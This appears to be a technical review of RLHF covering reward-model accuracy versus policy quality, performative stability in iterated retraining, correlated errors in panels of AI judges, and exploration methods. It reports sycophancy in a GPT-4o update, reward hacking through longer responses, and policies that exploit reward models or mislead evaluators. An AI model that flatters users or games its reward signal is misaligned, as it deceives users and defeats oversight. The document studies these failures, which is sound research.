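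A model trained on users' approval can become sycophantic and still pass a test that relies on that approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after three days because the model would endorse almost anything users said. Lambert explains in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture that summarises OpenAI's own account, that the training included a reward model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users preferred the update in comparative tests, and it also did well on offline benchmarks. Some expert testers had said that the model felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this before the release.

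### Stronger judges and panels of judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, often several at once, in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested how far this works. If $n$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, their average is only as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

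independent judges. For ten judges built from five small open models, the correlation was 0.21 and the effective number was 3.5. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/\bar\rho$, so even an unlimited number of judges like these would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

Hossain and colleagues then compared these judges with GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. They used two sets of comparisons with known answers, RewardBench and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF.

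| Dataset and panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, ten small-model judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
| RewardBench, three leading models | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, ten small-model judges | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, three leading models | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68% |

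The stronger judges made far fewer errors on RewardBench but only somewhat fewer on the safety data. On both datasets, they shared more of their remaining errors. Using a different company's model offered little protection against shared errors, since errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from one company.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) report that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong about 51 items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds of AI judge erred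 in the same places, and it lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible explanation.

A better judge can still solve the problem for a particular output. In the example with the three answers, the persuasive wrong answer wins because the judges overrate it by 2.5 points, and it is only 2 points worse than the careful answer. If a better judge halved that error, the policy with $\beta=0.1$ would give the persuasive answer about once in 18,000 responses instead of 94% of the time. But this holds only if the judge doesn't overrate another output enough for it to take the persuasive answer's place. Accuracy on a fixed test is an uncertain guide to whether that will happen, because training moves the policy towards whatever outputs the judge still overrates.

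There is less evidence on assisted judges. Wen and colleagues list several ways AI models could help human evaluators, such as writing critiques, generating test cases and debating each other. They note that most studies of these methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that RLHF makes more common.

### Is true reward just what judges prefer?

For some goals, there is no true reward apart from what people prefer. In that case $U=V$, the judges' error is zero by definition, and a stable reward model with full coverage gives the best policy. For example, Christiano and colleagues trained a player of the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars instead of overtaking them. The game's score rewards overtaking, but staying level counted as good because the researchers wanted it.

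The argument about judges' error holds if the same judges would change their verdict given more time or information, so it doesn't require a true reward independent of all human judgement. $U$ can then stand for their better-informed approval, and $b$ for the difference between that and the approval in the labels. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the correct answers were themselves human judgements, made without a time limit. People who approved of the robot's grasp would have rejected it if they had seen it from another angle, and a customer who bought a phone for a feature it lacks would soon find out.

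More time doesn't always improve a verdict, because a judge who spends another hour on a persuasive false argument may only become more convinced. There is more reason to treat the later verdict as representing $U$ if the judge has learned relevant facts in the meantime, such as what the passage says or whether the program passes additional tests.

The argument doesn't apply when no further facts would change the judges' minds. Someone who prefers a warm tone or a short answer isn't making a mistake, and Lambert argues that style is a real part of what people value in a model. Developers who treated such preferences as errors would be replacing the judges' taste with their own. Sycophancy is a mixed case. A person may rate a comforting answer higher because they wrongly think it accurate, or because they value the comfort and would still value it after learning that the advice was poor. We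 can't tell how much of the 9% increase in rated quality comes from each. If well-informed judges still disagree, there is no single $U$ to compare with $V$, so the size of the error depends on whose informed judgement the developers choose to follow.

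## Experiments that measure reward-model accuracy and policy quality separately

To test whether an accurate reward model leads to a good policy at a stable point, researchers must separately measure how well the reward model predicts judges' picks on the current policy's outputs and how good those outputs are by an independent standard. Most published studies instead measure accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons and never retrain the reward model. Wolf and colleagues, who applied the definition of performative stability to RLHF, ran the experiment that comes closest to the full retraining loop.

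### Four rounds of retraining with a simulated judge

Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better one. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these picks and used it to train a new policy. They ran four rounds of each configuration, nearly always with eight random seeds. During policy training, they regularly scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the new reward model and the gold model.

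First-round policies overoptimised badly, with gold scores falling below zero once their KL divergence from the initial policy exceeded about 200 nats. Fourth-round policies that had restarted from the initial policy kept positive gold scores even at that distance. The gap between the two models' average scores narrowed from round to round, and gold scores rose. For most configurations the gains became small after the third round, and all configurations still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

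The gold model both labels the pairs and measures the results, so the judges' error is zero by design. The experiment can therefore show the effects of missing coverage, scarce labels and small reward models, but not the effects of judges who approve of the wrong outputs.

The policies were also far from the exact KL-penalised solutions that the theory assumes. Wolf and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so a divergence of 200 nats incurred a penalty of only 0.02 reward points. The fixed number of training steps limited the policies much more than the penalty did. Gold scores may have levelled off because the loop was approaching a stable point, or because each new policy ran out of training steps at about the same place.

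### A small gap is not a high gold score

The gap between a policy's average score under its own reward model and its average score under the gold model can narrow without the gold score rising. Suppose one policy's responses average 2.2 under its own reward model and 2.0 under the gold model, while a second policy's average 0.1 and 0. The second policy has the smaller gap, 0.1 instead of 0.2, but is much worse. Stability depends only on whether the reward model's predictions could improve, so either policy could be stable.

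Averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of scores. They rescaled both sets of scores to the same mean and variance and computed the maximum mean discrepancy between them, which is zero when two distributions are identical. In every round, this discrepancy grew again once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

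Neither measure tests stability directly. If the gold model scores three responses at −1, 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them at 1, 0 and −1, the averages and the distributions both match, yet the reward model gets every comparison wrong. The rising gold scores show that the actual reward models did not reverse the ranking like this. But testing stability directly would require refitting the reward model on comparisons between the latest policy's outputs and checking whether its loss on fresh comparisons falls.

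The configuration that most closely matches the definition of performative stability trains each reward model only on the newest comparisons and restarts each policy from the initial one. It had only four seeds, fewer than the other configurations. In the fourth round, reward models trained only on the newest comparisons had consistently low discrepancy on the latest policy's outputs. But at distances of 50 to 200 nats, their policies had lower gold scores than policies whose reward models had trained on all the comparisons so far.

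Much of the advantage of keeping old comparisons may come from having more data, because it gave the fourth-round reward model 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. When the researchers mixed old and new comparisons but kept the total the same, the results were only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone.

The 160-million-parameter reward models also consistently produced higher gold scores than the 70-million-parameter ones. With the smaller models, averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds did no better than using only the latest one. With the larger models, using either the average or the lowest score gave results close to those from keeping all the data.

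### Policies carried over from one round to the next

Policies that continued from the previous round instead of restarting did worst. They overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of entropy, which left the policies with too little variety to improve. Policies that restarted each time, with reward models trained on the same kind of data mixture, improved in every round.

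The formula for the KL-penalised policy explains part of the narrowing. When a policy carries over, the penalty in each round applies to its distance from the previous policy, not from the original one. If the reward model stays the same, the exact solution after $k$ rounds is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A single round with $\beta$ divided by $k$ would give the same result. Suppose two responses are equally common at first and one scores a point higher. With $\beta=0.2$, the policy's odds in favour of the higher-scoring response are 148 to 1 after one round and about 485 million to 1 after four rounds.

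The policy would keep narrowing even if the reward model stopped changing. The data would then depend on the number of rounds as well as on the reward model, whereas the definition of performative stability assumes that the model in use alone determines the data. The definition therefore fits the restarted policies better than the ones that carried over.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a point between the previous round's starting and trained policies. Gold scores rose steadily on average, but the seeds that had overoptimised most did not recover. Restarting was the most reliable choice, although it limits how far a policy can improve, because each round has to relearn what the previous one learned.

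### Does a more accurate reward model give a better policy?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared many reward models in a single round of training. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. For each of relevance, factuality and completeness, they trained policies on reward models of varying accuracy, obtained by stopping reward-model training at different points. They then evaluated the policies with a separate reward model.

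| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models used in training | Accuracy of the reward model used for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

In each case, the best policy came from a reward model of moderate accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the most accurate reward models caused overfitting, but their results are weak evidence for this. The evaluators were only about a percentage point more accurate than the best reward models used in training, so a policy with a higher evaluation score did not necessarily give better answers. A result like this is also likely to arise by chance. If accuracy made no difference, the most accurate of 20 reward models would produce the best policy only one time in 20.

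Reward variance, which Razin and colleagues found to speed up training, does not explain the pattern either. The reward model that produced the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. All the accuracies come from a fixed test set, so they don't show how well any reward model predicted preferences on its own policy's outputs.

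Later work more often finds a weak relationship between reward-model accuracy and policy quality than an inverse one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a weak positive correlation and finds that similarly accurate reward models sometimes produce quite different policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest gave the best results on a test of difficult user requests, but a higher score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, did not always mean a better policy, and susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses.

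### Choosing among samples and training a policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the same kind of accuracy score with results from two uses of a reward model. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. For the first use, 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

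They then used 17 reward models to train that language model with PPO. The model initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with direct preference optimisation on the same preference data reached 60.3. Most reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.5 brought the policy to about the same level, so a more accurate reward model gave little benefit within this range.

Some reward models that did well on the benchmark and at picking responses were much worse for PPO. They had either been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO or started from a different model than the policy. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, for example, did poorly with a Tulu 3 policy, even though both descend from the same base model. Malik and colleagues found that several other benchmarks also predicted how well a reward model picks responses, but were poor predictors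 of its results in PPO.

Best-of-16 sampling and PPO differ in how far they move the policy. Picking the best of 16 responses gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\log 16-\tfrac{15}{16}$, or 1.84 nats, and the reward model scores only ordinary outputs of the original policy. PPO can move the policy to outputs unlike any in the benchmark, where the reward model may be less accurate. Malik and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the PPO policies' outputs, so their results don't show whether the mismatched reward models became inaccurate there or remained accurate and still provided a poor training signal.

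### Why some errors matter more than others

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the gold standard. The rank correlation between reward-model accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They explain this partly by showing that a mistaken score can speed up training.

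Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. The starting policy gives the best response 1% of the time and the mediocre one 30% of the time. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per response (its logit), policy-gradient training changes each logit at a rate equal to

$$\text{probability of the response}\times(\text{its reward}-\text{average reward})$$

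The average reward is −0.44, so the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.0144 and the mediocre one's at 0.372. The policy first concentrates on the mediocre response and may stay there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 is less accurate, but under it only the best response's logit rises, so the policy reaches the best response sooner. The accurate reward model would also lead this policy there if training went on long enough.

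Shang and colleagues therefore modified the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes about inferior responses that score below the policy's average. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better. Giving more weight to comparisons between responses the policy was likely to produce did not help consistently. But these weights used the starting policy's probabilities, so this result provides little evidence about accuracy on the trained policy's outputs.

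They also prove that wrong scores for responses the starting policy rarely gives have almost no effect on a training run of limited length. The effect is measured against a policy trained on the true reward for the same length of time, which would not have found a rare but excellent response either. The large shortfall that results when a reward model undervalues such a response is measured against the best available policy, so the two results are consistent.

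Accuracy may predict policy quality better when the test is closer to what the policy has to do. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of generally good responses, only one of which meets a particular user's wishes. Accuracy on these pairs predicted the results of both choosing among samples and PPO better than earlier tests of personalisation did. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. Their accuracy predicted RLHF results only weakly, but a score for the quality of their reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with those results on one dataset. This suggests that some reward models choose correctly for reasons that no longer hold when the outputs change.

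### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

A few studies from 2026 measure accuracy on the outputs the policy produces during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a reward model built by their company, FuturixAI. Without access to the correct answer, the model estimates the probability that a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. They used this estimate to train a policy with 1.7 billion parameters, and checked all 25,600 solutions it generated during training against an answer key that had no influence on the training.

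Training with the reward model raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%. A policy trained on the answer key itself reached 76.9%, while random rewards raised accuracy by an insignificant 0.65 points. The reward model's probabilities differed from the actual success rates on the policy's own solutions by an average of 0.074. In this case, a reward model that was fairly accurate on the policy's outputs produced a policy about as good as the one trained on the answer key.

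The error was almost twice as large, at 0.141, when they read the probabilities in the conventional way from the language model underlying their reward model. They had also predicted that the better calibrated reward would produce a better policy, but they found only partial support for the hypothesis that included this prediction. Calibration is a limited measure of a reward model. Agnihotri and Kapoor note that a model that always predicts the average success rate can be perfectly calibrated. Such a model would give every solution the same reward, so a policy could learn nothing from it.

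The reward model was less reliable on hard problems. When the policy was trained only on the 1,758 problems it had mostly failed before training, the reward model gave its solutions an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The trained policy scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% after training on the answer key, though the difference was not statistically significant. The reward model stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment does not show whether retraining it would have corrected the overconfidence.

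In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one policy's rating under its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. On the usual Elo scale, these ratings imply that the later policy would win 72% of comparisons with the earlier one under its own reward model, but only 15% under the gold standard.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the gold ratings fluctuated a lot. The policy that used the trained reward model lost 76 points in the last ten steps, while a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reward model gained 128. The fall is also measured from 803, the highest rating in the run, so some decline was likely.

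Comparing the later policy's outputs with the earlier policy's would reveal a decline in quality, but comparing the later outputs only with each other might not, if they had all become worse in the same way.

### Evidence that retraining on the policy's outputs helps

The experiments generally suggest that this kind of retraining improves policies. Wolf and colleagues found higher gold scores after several rounds, provided that the policies were restarted. In the 2022 iterated RLHF project, crowdworkers preferred the retrained policies.

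The source of the data also matters when a reward model trains only once. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained reward models on solutions from three language models, one of which was the policy itself. All three reward models became more accurate on new solutions from the same source as their training data. But the two trained on other models' solutions did not improve results on the final tasks, even though one of those models was stronger than the policy.

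*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* separates the benefit of matching the current policy from the benefit of new labels. Its method reuses the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that the current policy is more likely to produce than the initial policy was. A pair gets 100 times as much weight if both responses have become ten times as likely. In a two-dimensional example, a reward model fitted to the initial policy's outputs became inaccurate as the policy moved, and training stalled. Refitting with the new weights restored its accuracy and let the policy continue to improve. The method also did better than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

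Here the gain came from focusing a limited reward model's capacity on the responses that mattered for the current policy. But reweighting adds no new evidence, so if the old comparisons contain no example of an excellent response, the reward model still cannot learn how good such a response is.

Some methods retrain the reward model without new labels from judges. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume that a newly trained policy writes better responses than its predecessor. They update the reward model to prefer the newer policy's responses, leaving out pairs where the old reward model scored the older response much higher. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an AI-judged test that adjusts for response length, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% for repeated direct preference optimisation.

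Some of this 6.9-point advantage came before the reward model was retrained. Shi and colleagues' policy was already 4.8 points ahead of the comparable one after the first round of policy training, when the reward model had not yet been updated. Their assumption also fails when a policy has become worse by exploiting its reward model, which is exactly when retraining is supposed to help. In that case, the new labels will tend to favour the worse responses.

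Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, use the reward model's own scores to label the policy's outputs. Responses that score clearly above the expected score for their prompt count as good, and those clearly below it count as bad. The reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. Win rates for policies trained with the improved reward model also rose, from 51.7% to 54.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 30.2% to 33.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of more difficult requests. These labels contain no new information about what people prefer. They may make existing judgements more consistent, but they would also reinforce the low score of an undervalued response.

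*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) trained policies on mathematics problems, using the majority of a policy's own answers to each problem as the label. This produced most of the improvement that correct answers would have given, although the starting policy's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 difficult problems. Outdated labels led to much smaller updates than current ones. In this setting, how well the labels matched the current policy mattered more than how accurate they were.

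These studies show that using fresh data from the policy often improves it. However, they compare the retrained policy with an earlier policy or another training method, so they cannot measure how far it still is from the best available policy.

### What researchers have not yet tested

None of these experiments both repeated the loop until refitting no longer changed the reward model and compared the resulting policy with one trained directly on the true reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor made that comparison but did not refit the reward model. Wolf and colleagues did refit it, but they compared their policies only with each other, and four rounds may be too few to reach a stable point. Gauthier and colleagues ran 500 rounds with a Llama model but had no good measure of the true reward.

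The experiments also do not separate the possible causes of a shortfall. In Wolf and colleagues' work, a low gold score could result from good responses the policy never sampled, reward models that were too small, or having only 1,000 new labels per round. A cleaner experiment would include an excellent kind of response that the first reward model is known to undervalue, and count the rounds before the policy produces it. Simulations with six possible responses come close, but they are far simpler than a language model that can write almost any text.

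These experiments also don't test repeated retraining with judges who make systematic mistakes. Wen and colleagues used human evaluators who made such mistakes, but they trained each policy in a single round. After several more rounds of training on those evaluators' judgments, the policy might become even more misleading, or the evaluators might learn to recognise its misleading outputs.

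## Tests and training changes that address each cause

No single training change removes every cause of a shortfall. A larger reward model does not produce responses that nobody has sampled, and sampling more varied responses does not correct a judge's mistakes. Some remedies for one cause make another worse.

### Coverage of a better policy

If good responses are missing from the data, developers need comparisons from a source that produces them. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure a source's coverage by $C$, the largest value of $q(y)/\mu(y)$, where $q$ is the better policy and $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the labelled responses. A step from their proof bounds the undervaluation term of the shortfall inequality:

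$$\mathbb{E}_q[U-r]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_q\big[(U-r)^2\big]}\;\le\;\sqrt{C\;\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(U-r)^2\big]}$$

The first step holds because an average never exceeds the root mean square. The second step replaces $q$ with $\mu$, which reduces each response's weight by a factor of at most $C$.

In the example where the best response, B, has a true reward of 3.0 and a score of −1.0, the bound is 4.00 whether developers use outputs from the reference policy or the trained policy. But the error is easier to detect on the reference policy's outputs. That policy gives B a third of the time, so $C$ is 3 and the root-mean-square error is 2.3. The trained policy almost never gives B, so $C$ is about 30,000 and the error on its outputs is only 0.023. Since the mean squared error of a fit is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, developers would need about 10,000 times as many labels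 from the trained policy to get the same guarantee.

The training method determines which policies the data must cover. Song and colleagues prove that direct preference optimisation (DPO) on a fixed dataset needs data that cover every possible policy. Otherwise it can fit the comparisons well and still give probability to a response that the reference policy never produces. RLHF with a separate reward model needs the data to cover only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy, because bounded scores and the KL penalty keep the trained policy within that limit. But the limit can be large. With scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, it is 20 nats, and a policy at that distance can give a response about 500 million times as often as the reference policy does.

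Song and colleagues also added to DPO a KL penalty computed on the policy's own unlabelled outputs. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 44% to 51%, and the divergence from the reference policy fell from 69 to 49. The penalty keeps the policy away from responses that the data don't cover, but it requires extra sampling and does not help the policy find better responses.

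### Exploring with optimistic scores

Deliberate exploration gives uncertain responses the benefit of the doubt. If such a response is good, the policy gains reward. If it is bad, judges mark it down and the developers learn something. The method of Xie and colleagues, who constructed the case in which ordinary retraining takes exponentially long, works as follows:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy.
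2. Have a judge pick the better one, and add the comparison to all earlier ones.
3. Train the next policy to minimise the DPO loss plus $\alpha\sum_i\log\pi(\tilde y_i)$, where the $\tilde y_i$ are the responses drawn from the reference policy so far.

As far as the comparisons allow, the added term shifts probability away from the reference policy's usual responses and towards responses that the comparisons provide little information about. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls the strength of this shift.

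The guarantee for Xie and colleagues' online version of DPO depends on a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the best possible data distribution would cover all candidate policies. This coefficient can be small even if the reference policy covers them badly. In their two-response case it is at most 2, while the reference policy's own coverage ratio for the better response is $e^{1/(8\beta)}$, or about 270,000 with $\beta=0.01$. The number of comparisons needed to reach a shortfall of $s$ grows like $1/s^2$, with no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. The guarantee assumes that the class of policies contains the best one, and the new objective can be hard to optimise when $\beta$ is small. In a small experiment, the method matched other online versions of DPO with much less preference data.

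One common exploration bonus does not encourage exploration. It trains the reward model to increase the best achievable KL-penalised score, $\beta\log Z(x)$. But the reward model can do this by adding the same constant to every score, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that training with this bonus gives the same set of policies as training without it. With several other penalties in place of KL, the bonus favours responses that the reference policy already gives often.

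Subtracting the average score of the reference policy's responses removes the arbitrary constant:

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]$$

Maximising the right-hand side means lowering the probability of the reference policy's typical responses, as Xie and colleagues' extra term does. Li, Oh and Li instead propose adjusting rewards according to the reference policy's probabilities, so that rare responses gain more. In their experiments, this generally did better than repeated training without exploration.

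### Optimism against pessimism

Pessimism lowers uncertain scores, and optimism raises them. If pessimistic scores never exceed the true rewards, the overvaluation term $\mathbb{E}_p[r-U]$ in the shortfall inequality cannot be positive. The undervaluation term remains, and it is small only if the existing data cover the better policy. If optimistic scores never fall below the true rewards, the undervaluation term cannot be positive. The overvaluation term remains, but it depends on the current policy's own outputs, which developers can label in the next round.

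Pessimism therefore suits developers who have a good fixed dataset and cannot collect more labels. Song and colleagues cite a pessimistic method that needs the data to cover only the best policy, but note that it requires too much computation for language models. Optimism suits developers who can keep collecting labels and can tolerate some bad outputs in the meantime.

This example reuses responses A1, A2 and B, with $\beta=0.2$. It assumes that the reward model's scores are certain for A1 and A2 but uncertain by two points in either direction for B. The last column gives the expected number of pairs that compare B with A1 or A2, out of 5,000 pairs from the resulting policy.

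| True reward of B | Score used for B | Policy gives B | Average true reward | Useful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | −1.0 (plain) | 0.0033% | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | 1.0 (optimistic) | 42% | 1.81 | 2,440 |
| 3.0 | −3.0 (pessimistic) | 0.00000015% | 0.95 | 0.00002 |
| 0 | 1.2 (plain) | 67% | 0.32 | 2,230 |
| 0 | 3.2 (optimistic) | 99.998% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| 0 | −0.8 (pessimistic) | 0.009% | 0.95 | 0.9 |

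When B is good, the optimistic score is still two points too low, but it is high enough for judges to see B and correct the remaining error. With a pessimistic score, it takes about 20,000 times longer for judges to see B, which is how uncertainty penalties keep a low score from being corrected. When B is bad, the pessimistic score makes the policy avoid it immediately.

Optimism fails badly in the fifth row. The policy gives B so often that judges nearly always compare two copies of it, so the next round is unlikely to correct the score. Drawing the second response of each pair from the reference policy would solve this, because about 3,300 of the 5,000 pairs would then be useful.

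Exploration also wastes more outputs when many responses are uncertain. If there were 1,000 bad responses that nobody had compared, each as common under the reference policy as A1 and each with an optimistic score of 1.0, they would make up 99.9% of the policy's outputs. Almost all possible responses have never been compared, so a practical bonus must apply to groups of responses with similar features, so that the policy tests only a few from each group.

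### Which responses to compare

Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that even a bonus with a fixed constant can fail if the judges compare the wrong pairs. In their first example, one response has a true reward of 1 and two others have 0. Each response's bonus depends on how uncertain its advantage is over a fixed comparison policy, which mostly gives the good response. The good response's advantage over itself is certain, so it gets no bonus, while the two bad ones do. The policy then samples the bad responses and judges compare them with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one.

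With scores of at most 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the shortfall has at least a 16% chance of staying at 0.5 or more for about 11,000 comparisons. Progress can also be very slow if the second response always comes from a weak reference policy.

Li and Yan address this by comparing the current policy's response with one from the previous policy. The opponent improves along with the policy, and the comparison tests the advantage that made the current policy change. They prove that the average shortfall goes to zero without taking exponentially long, but only for a single prompt, and with constants that grow with the square of the number of possible responses. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) uses the same pairing with an explicit uncertainty bonus and extends the approach to penalties other than KL.

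Chen, Chen and colleagues, who pointed out that judges reveal little by rejecting weak opponents, change the opponent less often. Their method keeps one opponent policy for a whole interval, gives a bonus for the estimated chance of beating it, then replaces it with the policy training has produced. This removes another exponential factor from the number of comparisons required. In Xie and colleagues' guarantee, that number grows like $e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the range of true rewards, and this factor is about nine million when $R$ is 4. With Chen, Chen and colleagues' method, the number grows only as a power of $R$.

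### Mixing in outputs from other sources

Developers can also add good responses from elsewhere, such as text by experts or other models. This method doesn't require an estimate of uncertainty. If 50 of the 5,000 pairs compared an expert's copy of B with the policy's own output, B would win about 44 of them. Those results would determine B's score to within about half a point, and the next policy would give B nearly every time. The expense is in obtaining the outside responses, and the method can reveal only the kinds of response that the outside source can produce.

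Even when the reward model scores a good response correctly, the trained policy may rarely give it if the reference policy hardly ever does. If the reference policy gave B once in a million times and split the rest equally between A1 and A2, the best policy under the KL penalty with $\beta=0.2$ would give B only 3% of the time. Developers would have to lower $\beta$ or first train the reference policy on examples like B.

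Adding more of the policy's own outputs may not teach the reward model to recognize rare, excellent responses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) retrains a reward model without new human labels. For each instruction, the method samples ten responses, groups them by meaning, and treats a response from the largest group as better than one from the others. The policy's win rate in human evaluations rose from 55.1% to 57.4%. But a rare, excellent response would fall in a small group, so the method would label it as worse than a response from the largest group.

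### How sampling shapes repeated training

With unlimited labels and judges who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the choice of pairs does not affect an unrestricted reward model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, examine what happens when judges' preferences are less orderly. They study identity preference optimisation, which trains a policy to win comparisons against sampled responses. Its exact solution is

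$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

where $w(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats a response from the sampling distribution. (They write $\beta$ for the inverse of the quantity used here.)

Since $w$ depends on the opponents, so does the ranking. In the example below, judges narrowly prefer response 1 to each of the others, but they nearly always prefer response 2 to response 3. No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits these preferences.

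| Response | Beats 1 | Beats 2 | Beats 3 | Average, equal sampling | Average, 80% response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% | 55% | 53.3% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 45% | 50% | 95% | 63.3% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 45% | 5% | 50% | 33.3% | 41.5% |

Sampling the three responses equally puts response 2 first because it beats response 3 so often. Sampling mostly response 1, and the other two equally, restores the right order. Chen, He and colleagues prove that whenever one response beats every other in a majority of comparisons, some sampling distribution puts that response first, although the others may still be in the wrong order. They also prove that no fixed distribution does this for every pattern of preferences, so developers would need to learn something about the preferences before choosing a distribution.

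The outcome of repeated training depends on two settings. The first, $\lambda$, is the share of samples drawn from the current policy, with the rest drawn from a fixed source. The second, $\alpha$, is how strongly the reference policy follows the current one, from 0 (fixed) to 1 (always the latest policy). If preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the policy may never settle. Suppose each response beats the next 90% of the time, the fixed source and the original reference policy are uniform, $\alpha=0$, and $\beta=0.2$. The loop then oscillates if all samples come from the current policy ($\lambda=1$) but converges if only half do ($\lambda=0.5$).

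Mixing is less effective against narrowing. If the loop settles, the final policy satisfies the formula above with $\beta(1-\alpha)$ in place of $\beta$. Suppose 73% of judges prefer one of two equally common responses. Their average win rates then differ by 0.23 whatever the sampling distribution. The preferred response becomes 10 times as common as the other with $\beta=0.1$ and a fixed reference policy, but about 10 billion times as common with the same $\beta$ and $\alpha=0.9$. A fixed reference policy, as in loops that restart each round from the initial policy, therefore preserves variety better than mixed samples do.

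Chen, He and colleagues simulated these dynamics on preferences derived from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, with four responses per prompt. Oscillation and narrowing both increased with $\alpha$ and with $\lambda/\beta$, as the theory predicts. Only 118 cases had circular preferences, compared with 4,924 orderly ones, and some of the 118 were probably artefacts, because the researchers compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality such as correctness or length. The simulations used exact preference probabilities, so they do not show how often a real loop would miss a rare response.

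### Seeking the best return instead of stability

A different remedy applies when a policy changes its environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended stability and optimality from predictions to policies. A stable policy is the best one for the environment it creates. An optimal policy has the highest return when each policy is evaluated in the environment it creates.

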